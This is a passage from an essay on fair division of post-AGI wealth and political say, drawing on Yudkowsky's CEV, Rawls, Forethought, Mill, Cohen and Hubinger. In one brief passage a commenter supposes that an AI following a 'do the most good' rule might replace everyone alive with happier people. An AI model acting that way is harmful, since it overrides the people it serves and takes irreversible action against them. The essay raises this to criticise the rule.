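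Yudkowsky's rule also leaves open what a fair split is. He uses the Shapley value as an example, and in a simple game an even split is the obvious choice for strangers. But the bus driver could follow the rule while believing that the founder should get nothing, and the founder could follow it while believing that he should get 90. Most of their negotiations would then fail.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

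Rawls suggested that fair rules are the ones people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or place in society. Someone behind the veil can't favour founders, because she may turn out to be a bus driver.

Suppose ten people have 1,000 to share. Under one set of rules, one of them gets 910 and the other nine get 10 each. Under another, everybody gets 100. The average is the same, but most people value extra money less as they get richer. If doubling your wealth is worth the same to you whether you are rich or poor, a one-in-ten chance of 910 and a nine-in-ten chance of 10 is only as good as having about 16 for certain. People who didn't know which share they would get would therefore all choose the equal split.

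Rawls thought people behind the veil would choose his rule about the worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would aim for the highest average welfare. In this example, both rules lead to equal shares. People behind the veil might also accept a premium as an incentive, though not for work already finished.

In 2045, the founder can object that he knows who he is and would lose nearly everything by agreeing to bargain as if he didn't. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related point about imaginary agreements. If I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday I learn that it is worth a fortune, you can't make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, the founder might have signed away his future shares in 2012, when he had no idea whether his company would succeed. But he might also have signed many other things, and he didn't actually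 sign any of them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers reply that an imaginary contract is a thought experiment for finding out what reason requires, and was never meant to bind people directly. This is a good reply to Dworkin's point, but it only works on someone who already accepts that the experiment is set up correctly. The founder can say that a test of fairness that makes him forget who did the work is built on the assumption that the work doesn't matter, and people who believe in desert will agree with him.

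Voters can tax the founder without first winning this argument with him. They do need to decide for themselves what they think is fair, and the veil of ignorance is a decent way for a voter to notice when she is only favouring people like herself. But it gives the founder no selfish reason to accept the result.

### Signing before the winner is known

The founder's objection would fail if he had made a real agreement while he was still uncertain. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that some valuable deals are possible only while the parties are still uncertain. A homeowner, for example, can insure her house against a lightning strike only before it happens.

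Forethought's main example is a race between the United States and China. Each has 10 units of resources and a 50% chance of winning so decisively that it ends up with 10,000, while the loser ends up with 1. Both are averse to risk in the same way as the ten people behind the veil, so each values the gamble only as much as having 100 units for certain. If they agreed to take 5,000 each, both would have fifty times that.

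The deal gets harder to reach as one side pulls ahead. The table uses Forethought's figures to show the smallest guaranteed amount that each side should prefer to the race.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader would accept | Other side would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 631 | 16 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 |

An even split remains possible until the leader's chance of winning reaches about 92%. After that, the leader would still prefer a deal to the race, but only one that gave it most of the 10,000. Once it is certain of winning, it has nothing to gain from a deal. This example illustrates the founder's objection to the veil, and it suggests that an agreement is easiest to reach when nobody knows whom it will favour.

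Forethought thinks the same reasoning could apply to companies and individuals, and it doesn't always lead to equal shares. In another example, Beth agrees to pay Bill if private owners have received resources in space by 2060, and Bill agrees to pay Beth if they haven't. Bill values each extra star about as much as the last one, while Beth mostly wants to be safe from poverty. If private owners do get the stars, Bill will end up with more than Beth, but she will have no grounds to complain, because she chose the deal and he could have lost. The founder can't defend a larger share to the bus driver in this way, because the driver never agreed to the founder's gamble.

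These deals may not hold. A country that was about to win outright would have a strong reason to break its promise, and neither sanctions nor a bad reputation would worry it much. Forethought suggests that rivals could grow in step, so that neither ever got far enough ahead to cheat successfully, or could jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce the terms. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" about this, but nobody has tested any of it. Private deals can rely on courts, but in most countries with English-style law people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. If the founder and the researcher had agreed in 2012 to share whatever AI eventually brought them, their agreement might have been unenforceable for that reason.

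People can also sign deals they later regret. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the country's wealth. Many people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich. If the bus driver received a claim on distant galaxies in 2030, selling it for a month's rent might seem like a good deal. Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can commit, perhaps to 10%, and letting courts cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made.

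The bus driver most needs a deal with the companies, but they may negotiate without her. If five AI companies each had a 20% chance of winning everything, they could insure one another by agreeing to take a fifth each, which would leave her with nothing. She has a say only because her government can refuse to let the companies build, and that power may not last. In the first example, the builders got 55 because they could make only 10 without the public. If AI systems could one day do all the work, run the power stations and buy from one another, the builders might be able to make 90 without anyone's permission. Nash's rule would then give them 95 out of 100, even if nobody made a threat.

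## Should contributors have extra say over the future?

AI builders who no longer needed anyone's permission could decide who makes decisions from then on, and some might feel they had earned that power too.

Extra say takes more from other people than extra money does. If the economy doubles, a founder and a bus driver can both get richer. But shares of a decision always add up to 100%, so one person's share can grow only if someone else's shrinks. Suppose ten people have one vote each, and they give one of them ten extra votes as thanks. The other nine keep their votes, but each of those votes now counts for 5% of the total instead of 10%, and the person they thanked can outvote all nine together.

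Using influence also affects other people. The founder's yacht makes little difference to the bus driver, but his vote on who may settle a galaxy could affect all her descendants.

### When a 1% premium becomes power

Suppose society sets aside 1% of all resources for 100,000 contributors and divides the rest equally among 8.2 billion people. Everyone else gives up 1% of an equal share. If an equal share were $1.6 million a year, the 2035 dividend in *AI 2040*, the bus driver would lose $16,000 a year and might not notice. Each contributor would get a ten-millionth of all resources, which is about 830 ordinary shares, or $1.3 billion a year.

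If the contributors spent all of it on houses and holidays, they would have very little extra influence. But if everyone else spent a thousandth of their income on politics, the contributors could match the combined spending of all 8.2 billion with a tenth of their own income. Each would still have nearly $1.2 billion a year to live on. They would also find it much easier to organise, because there are so few of them.

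Their share could also grow, since people with $1.3 billion a year can save most of it. If the contributors' wealth grew by 5% a year and everyone else's by 3%, the contributors would own about 6.5% of everything after a century and half of it after 240 years. That may not be a long time for people who expect to live for thousands of years.

Some kinds of wealth give their owners political power directly. Whoever owns an empty galaxy decides who lives there and under what rules, unless a government decides first. A founder who owned a thousand galaxies would be a ruler even if he never donated to a politician.

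Giving contributors the premium in votes would be more direct. With 830 votes each, they would have 1% of all votes and could overturn a majority only if it was tiny. The table shows how this changes with larger shares, assuming that all contributors vote the same way.

| Contributors' share of all votes | Largest majority among everyone else that they could overturn |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 55.6% |
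| 25% | 66.7% |
| 40% | 83.3% |

The campaigner and the founder would rarely vote the same way, so these figures exaggerate the danger from contributors in general. They are more realistic for a group with a common interest, such as the owners of AI companies voting on how to tax AI companies.

A government could try to keep a wealth premium from turning into influence by limiting political spending, taxing very large fortunes and giving settlers in every galaxy the same rights, whoever owns it. These measures could work only if the contributors hadn't already bought control of the government. Making the premium smaller would be simpler. If each contributor got ten ordinary shares, the whole group would own about 0.012% of everything. Even if they spent all of it on politics, they would spend only an eighth as much as everyone else combined.

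### Yudkowsky's case for counting everyone equally

The best-known argument against giving AI builders a larger say comes from Yudkowsky's essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). To explain CEV, he imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and wanted to help Fred would not simply give him box A.

A superintelligence that followed CEV would do something similar for everyone. It would estimate what people would want if they knew the facts, had time to think, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these wiser versions of people broadly agreed. It would consider how strongly they wanted something as well as how many of them wanted it, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. It would also need less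 agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. CEV was meant only as a starting point, and people's wiser selves could replace it with a different system.

Nobody knows how to build this, but anyone who tried would have to decide whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". But "a priori" means "before looking at the particular case", so a contributor can reply that she has since earned a larger vote. The question is then whether his reasons still apply to someone who has earned something.

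One reason not to give the programmers extra say is that they could be wrong about morality. Even most people who opposed slavery in 1800 would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, which few people object to today, and our descendants may think just as badly of some of our moral views. The researcher who invents a brilliant safety method could be as wrong about morality as anyone else.

But this reason only shows that the programmers should not write their present opinions into the AI. It doesn't quite justify equal votes, because the programmers could still include only themselves, on the grounds that their wiser selves would bring in everyone else if that was right. The rest of the world would then have to trust them, and plenty of people have promised to share power and changed their minds once they had it. A small group that reasons about morality on its own also has nobody else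 to point out its mistakes.

Fairness is another reason not to give contributors extra say. Yudkowsky imagines a man, Dennis, who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Anyone may advise the programmers on how to treat people like Dennis, but the programmers delete the adviser's own name from the advice. Since hardly anyone else would recommend favoring Dennis, he gets nothing special.

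This works well against Dennis but less well against the researcher. "People who helped should count for more" has no names in it, so she could recommend it without breaking the rule. An adviser who didn't know whether she was a contributor would have a 1 in 82,000 chance of being one, so she would probably support extra votes only if she thought they would make the future better for everyone else.

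Yudkowsky's second test is harder for contributors to pass. He asks what he would want al-Qaeda's programmers to do if they were about to build a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would want them to include the whole world, so he concludes that he should do the same. By the same reasoning, a founder who thinks builders have earned extra votes must be willing to give them to the builder he trusts least.

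His last reason is that people should have no motive to fight over the AI. If only the winning team's values counted, every team would have a reason to finish first and skip the safety tests. A team with strong moral views would lose nothing by slowing down if everyone counted equally no matter who won. A premium of 1% of the votes leaves much less to fight over than total control, but people would still fight about who got onto the list.

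### Acting in an emergency

Somebody may object that a few people will have to take charge even if they don't want to. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this is quite likely. He would prefer a competent worldwide effort to manage the arrival of advanced AI, but he doesn't see one, so he expects that a small group may have to act to prevent a catastrophe.

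He argues that the group should stop once it has made the world safe enough that nobody could destroy it with AI, and should hand the larger questions to a process that lets people change their minds. It would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to lock in their morals two thousand years ago, and he thinks it would be a tragedy for any group to do so today, including his own. If the builders did their job properly, it would not matter much who they were.

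Some critics reply that every process favours somebody's values. There are many ways to estimate what a wiser person would want, and whoever picks one influences the future. Yudkowsky concedes this, and says that even handing decisions to humanity is a decision. So builders can't avoid having some extra influence, but choosing a method doesn't require them to give their own values extra weight.

The prospect of extra votes would also make emergencies more dangerous, because a founder who expected to gain influence by taking charge would have a motive to believe that an emergency had arrived. Others could trust his judgement a little more if he expected to gain nothing.

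### A veto for contributors

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* is a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped create. It contains a later proposal, meant to deal with the "selfish bastards" problem, that does give contributors a special role.

Suppose Fred pays Grace to build a superintelligence that will follow CEV, and Evelyn decides not to oppose them. Suppose also that 90% of humanity would still want to be able to own artificial people as slaves, even after learning everything and thinking for a very long time. The usual reasons for sharing control would then no longer apply. Being fair to the 90% would be horribly unfair to the artificial people. The 90% never supported the project, so leaving them out would not betray anyone who had helped. And Evelyn, Fred and Grace would have no reason to consider them wiser judges. Normally a minority with strong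 feelings could block the plan, but here the 90% would enjoy their slaves so much that their wishes would outweigh the minority's.

The proposal works like this:

1. The AI estimates what everyone alive would want, counting each person equally. It removes any worries that people have about the check that follows.
2. It then estimates what the contributors would want, giving more weight to people who contributed more. The contributors approve or reject the result for everyone, but they can't edit it. They also can't reject it because they hope to get something better. They only decide whether it is too horrible to allow.
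3. If they approve, the AI carries out the result.
4. If they reject it, the AI repeats the first step but leaves out the parts of people's thinking that would ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
5. The contributors vote again. If they approve, the AI carries out the new result. If they reject it, the AI shuts down safely, and people either think again or follow a fallback plan that they agreed on earlier.

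The would-be slave owners can't easily complain about the fourth step, because if there is nothing wrong with ignoring other people's wishes, there is nothing wrong with ignoring theirs.

Arbital suggests weighting contributors by some mixture of what they achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did compared with what they could have done. Ruth, whose technique failed, would score well on the second and third measures, and Colin, who ran the wrong test, only on the first. A bus driver who gave ten dollars a month, the most she could spare, would get full marks on the third. The proposal gives no formula for the mixture, so it leaves all the earlier difficulties about measuring contributions unsolved.

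The check also isn't a reward, since the page justifies it with the principle that "our own power may not be used against us". A locksmith may refuse to open a door for someone he thinks is a burglar, even though he has no right to decide who lives in the house. Evelyn, Fred and Grace are in a similar position, because the terrible result would come from something they built or allowed. This may justify letting them refuse, but it doesn't give them a claim to extra galaxies or a permanent second vote.

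The proposal doesn't justify giving a real committee of contributors the same veto in 2045. A veto usually gives its holder much more power than it appears to, because the holder can bargain with it. An American president can shape laws without vetoing any of them, because Congress knows what he will refuse to sign. The founder could likewise offer to approve the public's plan if it included a thousand galaxies for him. The proposal prevents this by having the AI remove strategic thoughts from its estimates of what people want, but nobody can remove them from a living founder's mind.

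The fallback, or "disagreement point" in bargaining theory, matters just as much. If a second rejection left the AI companies in charge, their owners might gain a lot by rejecting everything. Under the rules, the AI must ignore that motive, but it would be much safer to choose a fallback that no contributor would prefer.

The contributors might also be the selfish ones. The check helps only if they are more likely to reject a horrible result than a good one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the result for everyone is horrible. If the contributors reject four in five horrible results and one in fifty good ones, they prevent a disaster 4% of the time and reject a good result 1.9% of the time. If they reject one in ten good results instead of one in fifty, the chance of rejecting a good result rises to 9.5%. Rejecting a good result does less damage than a disaster, since the AI tries again,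 but there is no evidence about which set of numbers is more realistic.

Changing how the AI combines votes may protect people better than giving some of them extra weight. Arbital's page suggests that a few committed vegans could protect animals without any special status, because most people would gain little from harming animals and would not resist hard. But this depends on what happens when negotiations fail. In one method, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a person chosen at random then decides everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that a small group that wants to harm others could exploit this. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. The random choice is then worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so the 1% could demand every resource in exchange for doing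 no harm. In a 2023 note on the page, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the method.

### Would equal votes keep the peace?

Equal votes might reduce conflict because they are the obvious choice. The American economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose noon at Grand Central Station, which has no special advantage as a meeting place except that people expect each other to think of it. People who disagree about who should control AI may similarly settle on one vote for each living person because they expect others to do the same.

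One commenter on the Arbital page doubts this. A rich person could propose weighting people by their present influence, and an old-fashioned person could propose counting everyone who has ever lived. The commenter thinks that none of these options, including equal votes, stands out enough to end the argument. More importantly, someone who wanted to avoid conflict would naturally give each person enough influence that they had no reason to fight. Equal votes would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. A founder who has 1% of the control over AI today would see their share shrink by a factor of about 82 million, and they could cause much more trouble than the bus driver could.

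The commenter accepts the usual answer, that the future will be so rich that nobody needs to fight, only for people who just want to live happy, normal lives. Many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and they can't all get their way however rich they are. A reply points to two newly added parts of the page, including the one about selfish bastards, so the contributor check is partly an answer to this objection. Under the proposal, the founder would lose almost all his influence, but he would know that his own machine could not be used for something he found horrifying.

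Commenters had the same argument about *Moral Alignment*, a forum post which proposes that AI should serve all sentient beings. One argued that people should decide whom to include in CEV based on whose cooperation they need, not on who matters morally, and that anyone who cares about animals can use their own share to protect them. Another, who had never heard of a negotiation that ended with everyone in the world counting equally, replied that on this view AI company employees and heads of state would get far more than an equal share. The first commenter still preferred equal votes, because any reasonable division would be enormously better than a fight, and the simplest rule gives people the least to argue over.

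Equal votes have some practical benefits. If votes depended on contributions, people would have to settle arguments about luck, credit and harm while still racing each other. Equal votes require only a headcount, although people would still argue about whether to count children and animals. More complicated rules also make it easier for someone powerful to hide an advantage.

The argument is a weak defence of the bus driver's say, though. If people should have a say because others need their cooperation, she should lose hers when AI can do her job and her government can no longer stop anyone. The same reasoning excludes some contributors. Arbital leaves out dead people, such as the mathematician I. J. Good and the physicist Leo Szilard, partly because they can't protest. Good wrote in the 1960s about machines that could design better machines, but he gets no vote. To defend the bus driver's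 vote in 2045, when she may have no bargaining power, we have to say that taking it away would be unfair.

### What people gain when power is spread out

There is also a selfish reason to spread power widely, which might persuade someone who doesn't care about fairness. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to extreme poverty or happy civilisations in distant galaxies. Each person wants them a little, but not enough to pay for them alone.

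Suppose a million people own a galaxy each, and each person values a galaxy spent on their own private projects a thousand times as much as one spent on a goal they all share. If they act separately, each spends their galaxy on private projects. If they all agree to spend their galaxies on the shared goal, each gets a million galaxies' worth of something they value a thousandth as much, so by their own standards they are all a thousand times better off.

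Forethought also gives an example with money. Each person's satisfaction is

$$u_i = \sqrt{x_i} + 0.025\,y_i + (5 \times 10^{-12})\,g$$

Here $x_i$ is what the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, $y_i$ is what they spend on private projects, and $g$ is what the whole world spends on the shared goal. A dollar spent on private projects is worth five billion times as much to them as a dollar spent on the shared goal, so nobody would contribute alone. But if ten billion people each agree to give a dollar, each loses 0.025 in value from private projects and gains 0.05 from the shared goal.

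| Who controls $100 trillion | Basics | Private projects | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | nearly everything | nothing |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

The same reasoning applies to a premium for contributors. People gain from pooling everything if their share of the world's resources is smaller than the value they put on the shared goal divided by the value they put on their private projects. If 1% is set aside for 100,000 contributors, the bus driver owns about one part in 8 billion, so she gains as long as she values her own projects less than 8 billion times as much as the shared goal. Each contributor owns one part in 10 million, so the limit for them is 10 million times. For a founder who owned a thousandth of everything, the limit would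 be only a thousand times.

Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. If so, a 1% premium spread over 100,000 people would usually do little harm to this kind of cooperation. Giving the same 1% to ten founders would do much more harm, because each would probably prefer to keep his share for himself. On this argument, the number of people who share a premium matters more than its total size.

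Spreading power is not enough on its own, because everyone would prefer that others pay for shared goals. Voluntary agreements may not solve this. With very advanced technology, people might even alter their own minds to stop caring about a shared goal, so that nobody could ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely and having governments that can tax people to pay for what they vote for.

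The result also depends on what people will want. Many people today give away a roughly fixed part of their income however much good it would do, and if that continues, it makes no difference who holds power. Concentrating power can even leave more for a shared goal. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and one unit fully satisfies anyone's private wishes. A dictator would keep one and spend 99 on the goal, while ten equal people would keep ten and spend 90. But the dictator would also choose the goal, and the other nine might not share it.

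### Extra votes for better judgement

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted some people to have more votes than others. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that everyone with an interest in a decision has a claim to a voice, but not necessarily to an equal one. If two business partners disagreed and one was wiser or better informed, he saw no reason to give their opinions the same weight. In an 1859 essay, he had suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a lawyer or a doctor.

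Some countries have given certain citizens extra votes. From 1893 to 1919, Belgian men could have up to three votes, depending on things like property and education. Some British graduates and business owners had a second vote until Parliament abolished the practice in 1948.

Mill thought that extra votes should come from competence, and he disliked giving them to people just for being rich. He also thought that the people with extra votes should never be able to outvote everyone else combined. Our 100,000 contributors, with 1% of the votes, would stay within that limit. But Mill would have thought 830 votes each was excessive, since his own proposal gave a doctor six.

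The main difficulty for contributors is that Mill's argument gives more say to people who are likely to make good decisions, while a reward is for what someone has already done. The researcher's knowledge of how to tell whether an AI is hiding its aims is an excellent reason to listen to her about AI safety, but hardly a reason to give her more votes on how to divide galaxies or whether animals have rights. The argument supports the founder even less, because the best-known example of his judgement is a decision to go ahead when he thought there was a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody.

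Critics have also asked why Mill stopped at extra votes. He called it a "personal injustice" to deny anyone a vote. But if the purpose of votes is to produce good government, it isn't obvious why we shouldn't take them away from people who use them badly. Turner (*What justifies electoral voice?*, 2024) finds part of the answer in Mill's view that voting lets people communicate their interests and perspective as well as their ideas about the common good. Even with 830 votes, the researcher could not communicate the bus driver's interests and perspective, because she doesn't know what the bus driver's life is like.

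Other philosophers think votes serve purposes besides getting good results. Cerovac's *Plural Voting and J. S. Mill's Account* describes a view on which a fair procedure, such as one that gives every citizen an equal chance to take part, can make a decision legitimate whatever the outcome. On that view, the researcher would not earn a second vote, however wise they were.

Mill did not think that extra votes insulted anybody. He thought only "a fool of a peculiar description" would take offence at the idea that others' opinions deserve more weight. *Rejecting Mill on Plural Votes* (2013) disputes both this and his claim that the extra votes would be beneficial. Mill has a point about expertise, since few patients feel insulted when a surgeon knows more than they do. But if the extra votes are a prize for past work, a bus driver gets a smaller say in her grandchildren's future because of the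 job she had in the 2020s, and I don't think anyone would call her a fool for minding.

A better argument for giving contributors extra votes is that they may have better values. Someone who spent fifteen years on low pay trying to protect strangers probably cares about other people more than most of us do, and a future she helped shape might be kinder. This is plausible for Ruth. But the list of contributors would also include people who worked on AI for money or fame, and anyone who wanted power would try to get onto it. Having better values may also make little difference, if Forethought is right that people who care only a little about others will still pay for shared goals when they can act together.

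Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would remove most of Mill's reason for giving educated people extra votes, because it is based on what people would want if they knew everything relevant. The idealized version of a bus driver would understand AI as well as an AI researcher does. In an ordinary election in 2045, where voters still know as little as they do now, the researcher's knowledge would be useful to everyone, but people could get it by asking her, without giving her extra votes.

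## What a promise of rewards would encourage

Promising people money, galaxies or extra votes might be worthwhile even if they don't deserve them, provided the promise makes a good future more likely. People tend to do more of whatever pays well, so if building AI quickly makes engineers rich while checking it for hidden aims pays a charity worker's salary, many talented people will choose to build. The bus driver might therefore vote to reward safety work because her own life is at stake, even if she doesn't feel grateful to anyone.

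### How much innovators keep

Inventors usually receive only a small part of the benefit they create. In 2004 William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated that innovators in the United States keep about 2.2% of what their innovations are worth to society, after subtracting the cost of producing them. He studied how prices and profits changed as American businesses outside farming became more productive between 1948 and 2001. Most of the gains went to customers through lower prices rather than to firms as profit. Nordhaus estimated that a firm keeps about 7% of the gain from a new idea at first, and that its share shrinks by about a fifth each year as rivals catch up.

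The 2.2% figure is an average over a whole economy, so a single firm may keep far more or far less. It counts profits but not inventors' wages. Publicly funded science also raised productivity in those years, which makes the firms' share of the total look smaller. AI companies might keep more, because few firms can afford to build the most advanced systems, or they might keep less if cheap copies appear within months.

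In Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), the economist Don Boudreaux asks why innovators work for so little money, and mentions Nordhaus's own suggestion that they are too optimistic about their chances. According to Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004), fame makes up for some of the money they don't receive. The safety researcher in the earlier example did even worse than most innovators. If her method was worth $800 billion to the public, an average innovator would have kept $17.6 billion of that, while she might have earned $1 million in wages over the same years.

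People can conclude from these numbers that society should pay innovators much more, since it gets $100 of benefit for every $2.20, or that there may be no need to pay more, since it already gets a great deal of innovation for $2.20.

Successful innovators also have to cover the cost of failures. *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*, from the American technology policy institute ITIF, gives the example of drug companies, which win approval for only 13.8% of the drugs that enter clinical trials. If trials cost the same for every drug, the revenue from each approved drug would have to cover trials for about seven drugs, including itself.

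### The smallest premium that works

Someone who offers a reward only as an incentive has no reason to offer more than it takes to change what people do. Suppose that in 2026 a government considers promising a premium to everyone who does useful safety work. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Premium promised to each person | People who do the work | Total cost | Cost of each additional person |
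|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | Nothing | |
| $1 million | 6,000 | $6 billion | $1.5 million |
| $10 million | 8,000 | $80 billion | $37 million |
| $100 million | 8,200 | $820 billion | $3.7 billion |

The smallest premium looks like a bargain if 4,000 extra people would noticeably reduce the danger. Raising it from $10 million to $100 million costs another $740 billion and attracts only 200 more people. Most of that money goes to people who would have done the work for less, including 2,000 who would have done it for no premium. In Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets*, Alexander makes a similar complaint about funders who merely announce that they might reward good deeds later. He thinks this at best encourages a few more people to do cheap things they might have done anyway.

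A prize in 2045 is also a poor way to motivate someone in 2026, because she can collect it only if everything has gone well, in which case she will be rich anyway. Suppose she earns $60,000 today, the citizens' dividend reaches $1.6 million a year, and a 50% rise in income is worth the same to her at any level. An extra $800,000 a year in 2045 would then motivate her no more than a $30,000 raise today, even if she were certain to live to collect it. A fund that wanted her to work on safety should give her the raise. The prize makes more sense if it is something she won't already have plenty of, such as ownership of galaxies.

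The necessary premium also depends on how many people can do the work, and a government can change that. If universities trained another 10,000 safety researchers, the government could get the same amount of work for a much smaller premium.

### Cohen's kidnapper

People may not be justified in asking for even the smallest effective premium. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen made this objection to a tax cut in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991). In 1988 Nigel Lawson, the British chancellor, had lowered the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of the cut said that talented people would work harder and that the poor would benefit. Cohen accepted both claims for the sake of argument and asked who was making them true.

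He compared this with the argument that parents should pay a kidnapper because children should be with their parents and theirs will not come home otherwise. A family friend could sensibly make that argument, but the kidnapper would disgrace himself by making it, because he is the only reason the child won't come home.

Cohen then imagined highly paid managers explaining to poor people why taxes on managers should stay low. They would have to say that they could work just as hard at a 60% tax rate, that this would help the poor more than any other available option, and that they would still be much better off than their audience, but that they would refuse. Cohen thought they would have no good answer if a poor person asked them to justify refusing. His general test for such arguments was whether any member of a society could use them to justify a policy to any other member. If an argument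 fails this test, accepting it means treating some people as outsiders whom everyone else must placate.

High earners might reply that they are unable to work as hard for less, but Cohen thought that most of them were merely unwilling. He conceded that someone whose work is miserable can fairly ask for more money, because the extra pay only makes up for the misery. He also conceded that everyone may pursue their own interests to some reasonable extent, but he thought this modest right could not justify the extremes of wealth and poverty in Britain. *The Permissibility of Prerogative Grounded Incentives in Liberal Egalitarianism* (2005) considers how much extra pay this right allows, and treats the view that talented people should simply be grateful for their talent as one Cohen would not welcome.

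Samuel Scheffler pointed out that some motives can't be "summoned at will". A runner may need competition to reach her fastest time, and money might motivate people in a similar way. Cohen accepted that he had not ruled this out.

His objection applies most clearly to the founder. If he says he will skip the safety tests unless the public promises him galaxies, he is asking for payment to do what he already has a duty to do. The researcher is in a better position, because she had no duty to spend her life on AI safety and could have become a violinist instead. Cohen's concession about burdens also covers Ruth's $3.6 million, because repaying her would make her no better off than if she had taken the better-paid job.

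But parents are often right to pay a kidnapper, as Cohen says, and the public might be right to pay the founder. The objection only rules out the founder's argument that the arrangement is fair because it works. He could still appeal to desert or ownership, which Cohen deliberately left out of these lectures.

The wealth people have in 2045 also weakens the objection. Cohen mainly objected to some people leading hard lives while others are rich, and he said the socialists he had in mind had no strong opinion about inequality between millionaires and billionaires. If the bus driver receives $1.6 million a year, a premium for the founder leaves nobody in need. But when the founder made his demand in 2026, the bus driver stood to lose her life, so few threats to withhold work could be worse.

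### Hubinger's four rules

In a forum post written before February 2024, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, compared four rules for dividing the future's resources by asking how people would act today if they expected each rule to be followed. He thought the obvious solution was to ask a trustworthy superintelligence how to divide the resources, but that people should think about the question in advance because their expectations affect how they behave now.

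| How the rule divides resources | What it encourages now | What could go wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| By current control of AI and other resources | Gaining control of AI instead of making it safe | Owners may do terrible things with their wealth |
| Equally among people alive today | Spreading one's ideals and having many like-minded children | The present generation rules over everyone born later |
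| By whatever does the most good | Nothing harmful, but nothing useful either | People alive today may refuse to agree to it |
| By the social value of each person's past actions | Doing as much good as possible | People who did good in the past may not continue |

Hubinger thought some combination of doing the most good and rewarding past contributions was probably the best of these options. He considered it a failure for an AI to follow any rule in the table by itself other than doing the most good, and that included the rule that rewards contributors. He advised selfish readers mostly to try to avoid dying, but to bet on past contributions rather than ownership or a headcount if they wanted a large share of a good future. If enough people believed this, the belief alone would encourage them to do good, though it is a separate question whether a reward that nobody has formally promised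 can motivate anyone.

Commenters challenged parts of the table. One defended equal shares, saying that people who care about future people can use their own shares to help them, and that advanced AI will arrive too soon for anyone to gain an advantage by having more children. Another suggested that the rule of doing the most good could encourage harmful behavior. An AI following it might decide to replace everyone alive with happier people, which would give anyone who expected this a strong selfish reason to stop the AI.

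In *evhub's Shortform* in February 2024, Hubinger argued that capitalism works well today partly because it rewards people for working and investing wisely, and that society will no longer need those rewards once AI can do both better. He added that competition would favour owners who put everything into acquiring more resources over those who spent some on making lives better. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that dividing the galaxies equally and then letting people trade would not clearly be a catastrophe. He guessed that it might be five or ten times worse than the ideal, an enormous loss that would still leave a very good future.

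### A selfish gamble with everyone's lives

Hubinger wrote that rewarding past contributions "obviously creates the best incentives" for people alive today. One commenter replied with an example where the incentives are terrible. Suppose a founder has a plan with a 10% chance of saving the world and a 90% chance of killing everyone. If he stands aside, somebody else has a 15% chance of saving it. Everybody else would want him to stand aside, but the promised reward would encourage him to go ahead.

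A selfish founder who goes ahead collects the premium if he succeeds. If he fails, he dies, as he probably would have anyway, and nobody is left to punish him. If an ordinary life in a good future counts as 1 and death as 0, standing aside for someone with a 15% chance of success is worth 0.15 to him. If the premium makes his future twice as good as an ordinary one, going ahead with a 10% chance is worth 0.20, so he goes ahead. The table shows the lowest chance of success that he would accept rather than let someone else try with a 15% chance.

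| Value of his future with the premium, compared with an ordinary one | Lowest chance he would accept | Expected extra deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 13.6% | about 110 million |
| 1.5 times | 10% | 400 million |
| 10 times | 1.5% | about 1.1 billion |
| 100 times | 0.15% | about 1.2 billion |

Few people are completely selfish. Even if the premium made his future 100 times as good, the founder would stand aside from the 10% plan if he cared about everyone else's survival about 200 times as much as about his own ordinary future. Roughly speaking, such a person would die to lower the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. Some founders would do that, but the public can't easily tell which ones. A founder can also avoid the choice by convincing himself that his own chance is really 20%, and the premium gives him a motive to believe it.

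### Repairing the incentive

One fix is to reward people for what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, just as we might judge a surgeon's decision by what she knew at the time. This is especially hard with a new technology. If a plan had a 20% chance of working, that probably means nobody knew whether the method works nearly every time or almost never, rather than that it works one time in five. Once it has worked, an evaluator who studies it will find that it was almost bound to succeed, and may conclude that the founder took hardly any risk. To judge the founder fairly, the evaluator has to ignore what everyone has learned since.

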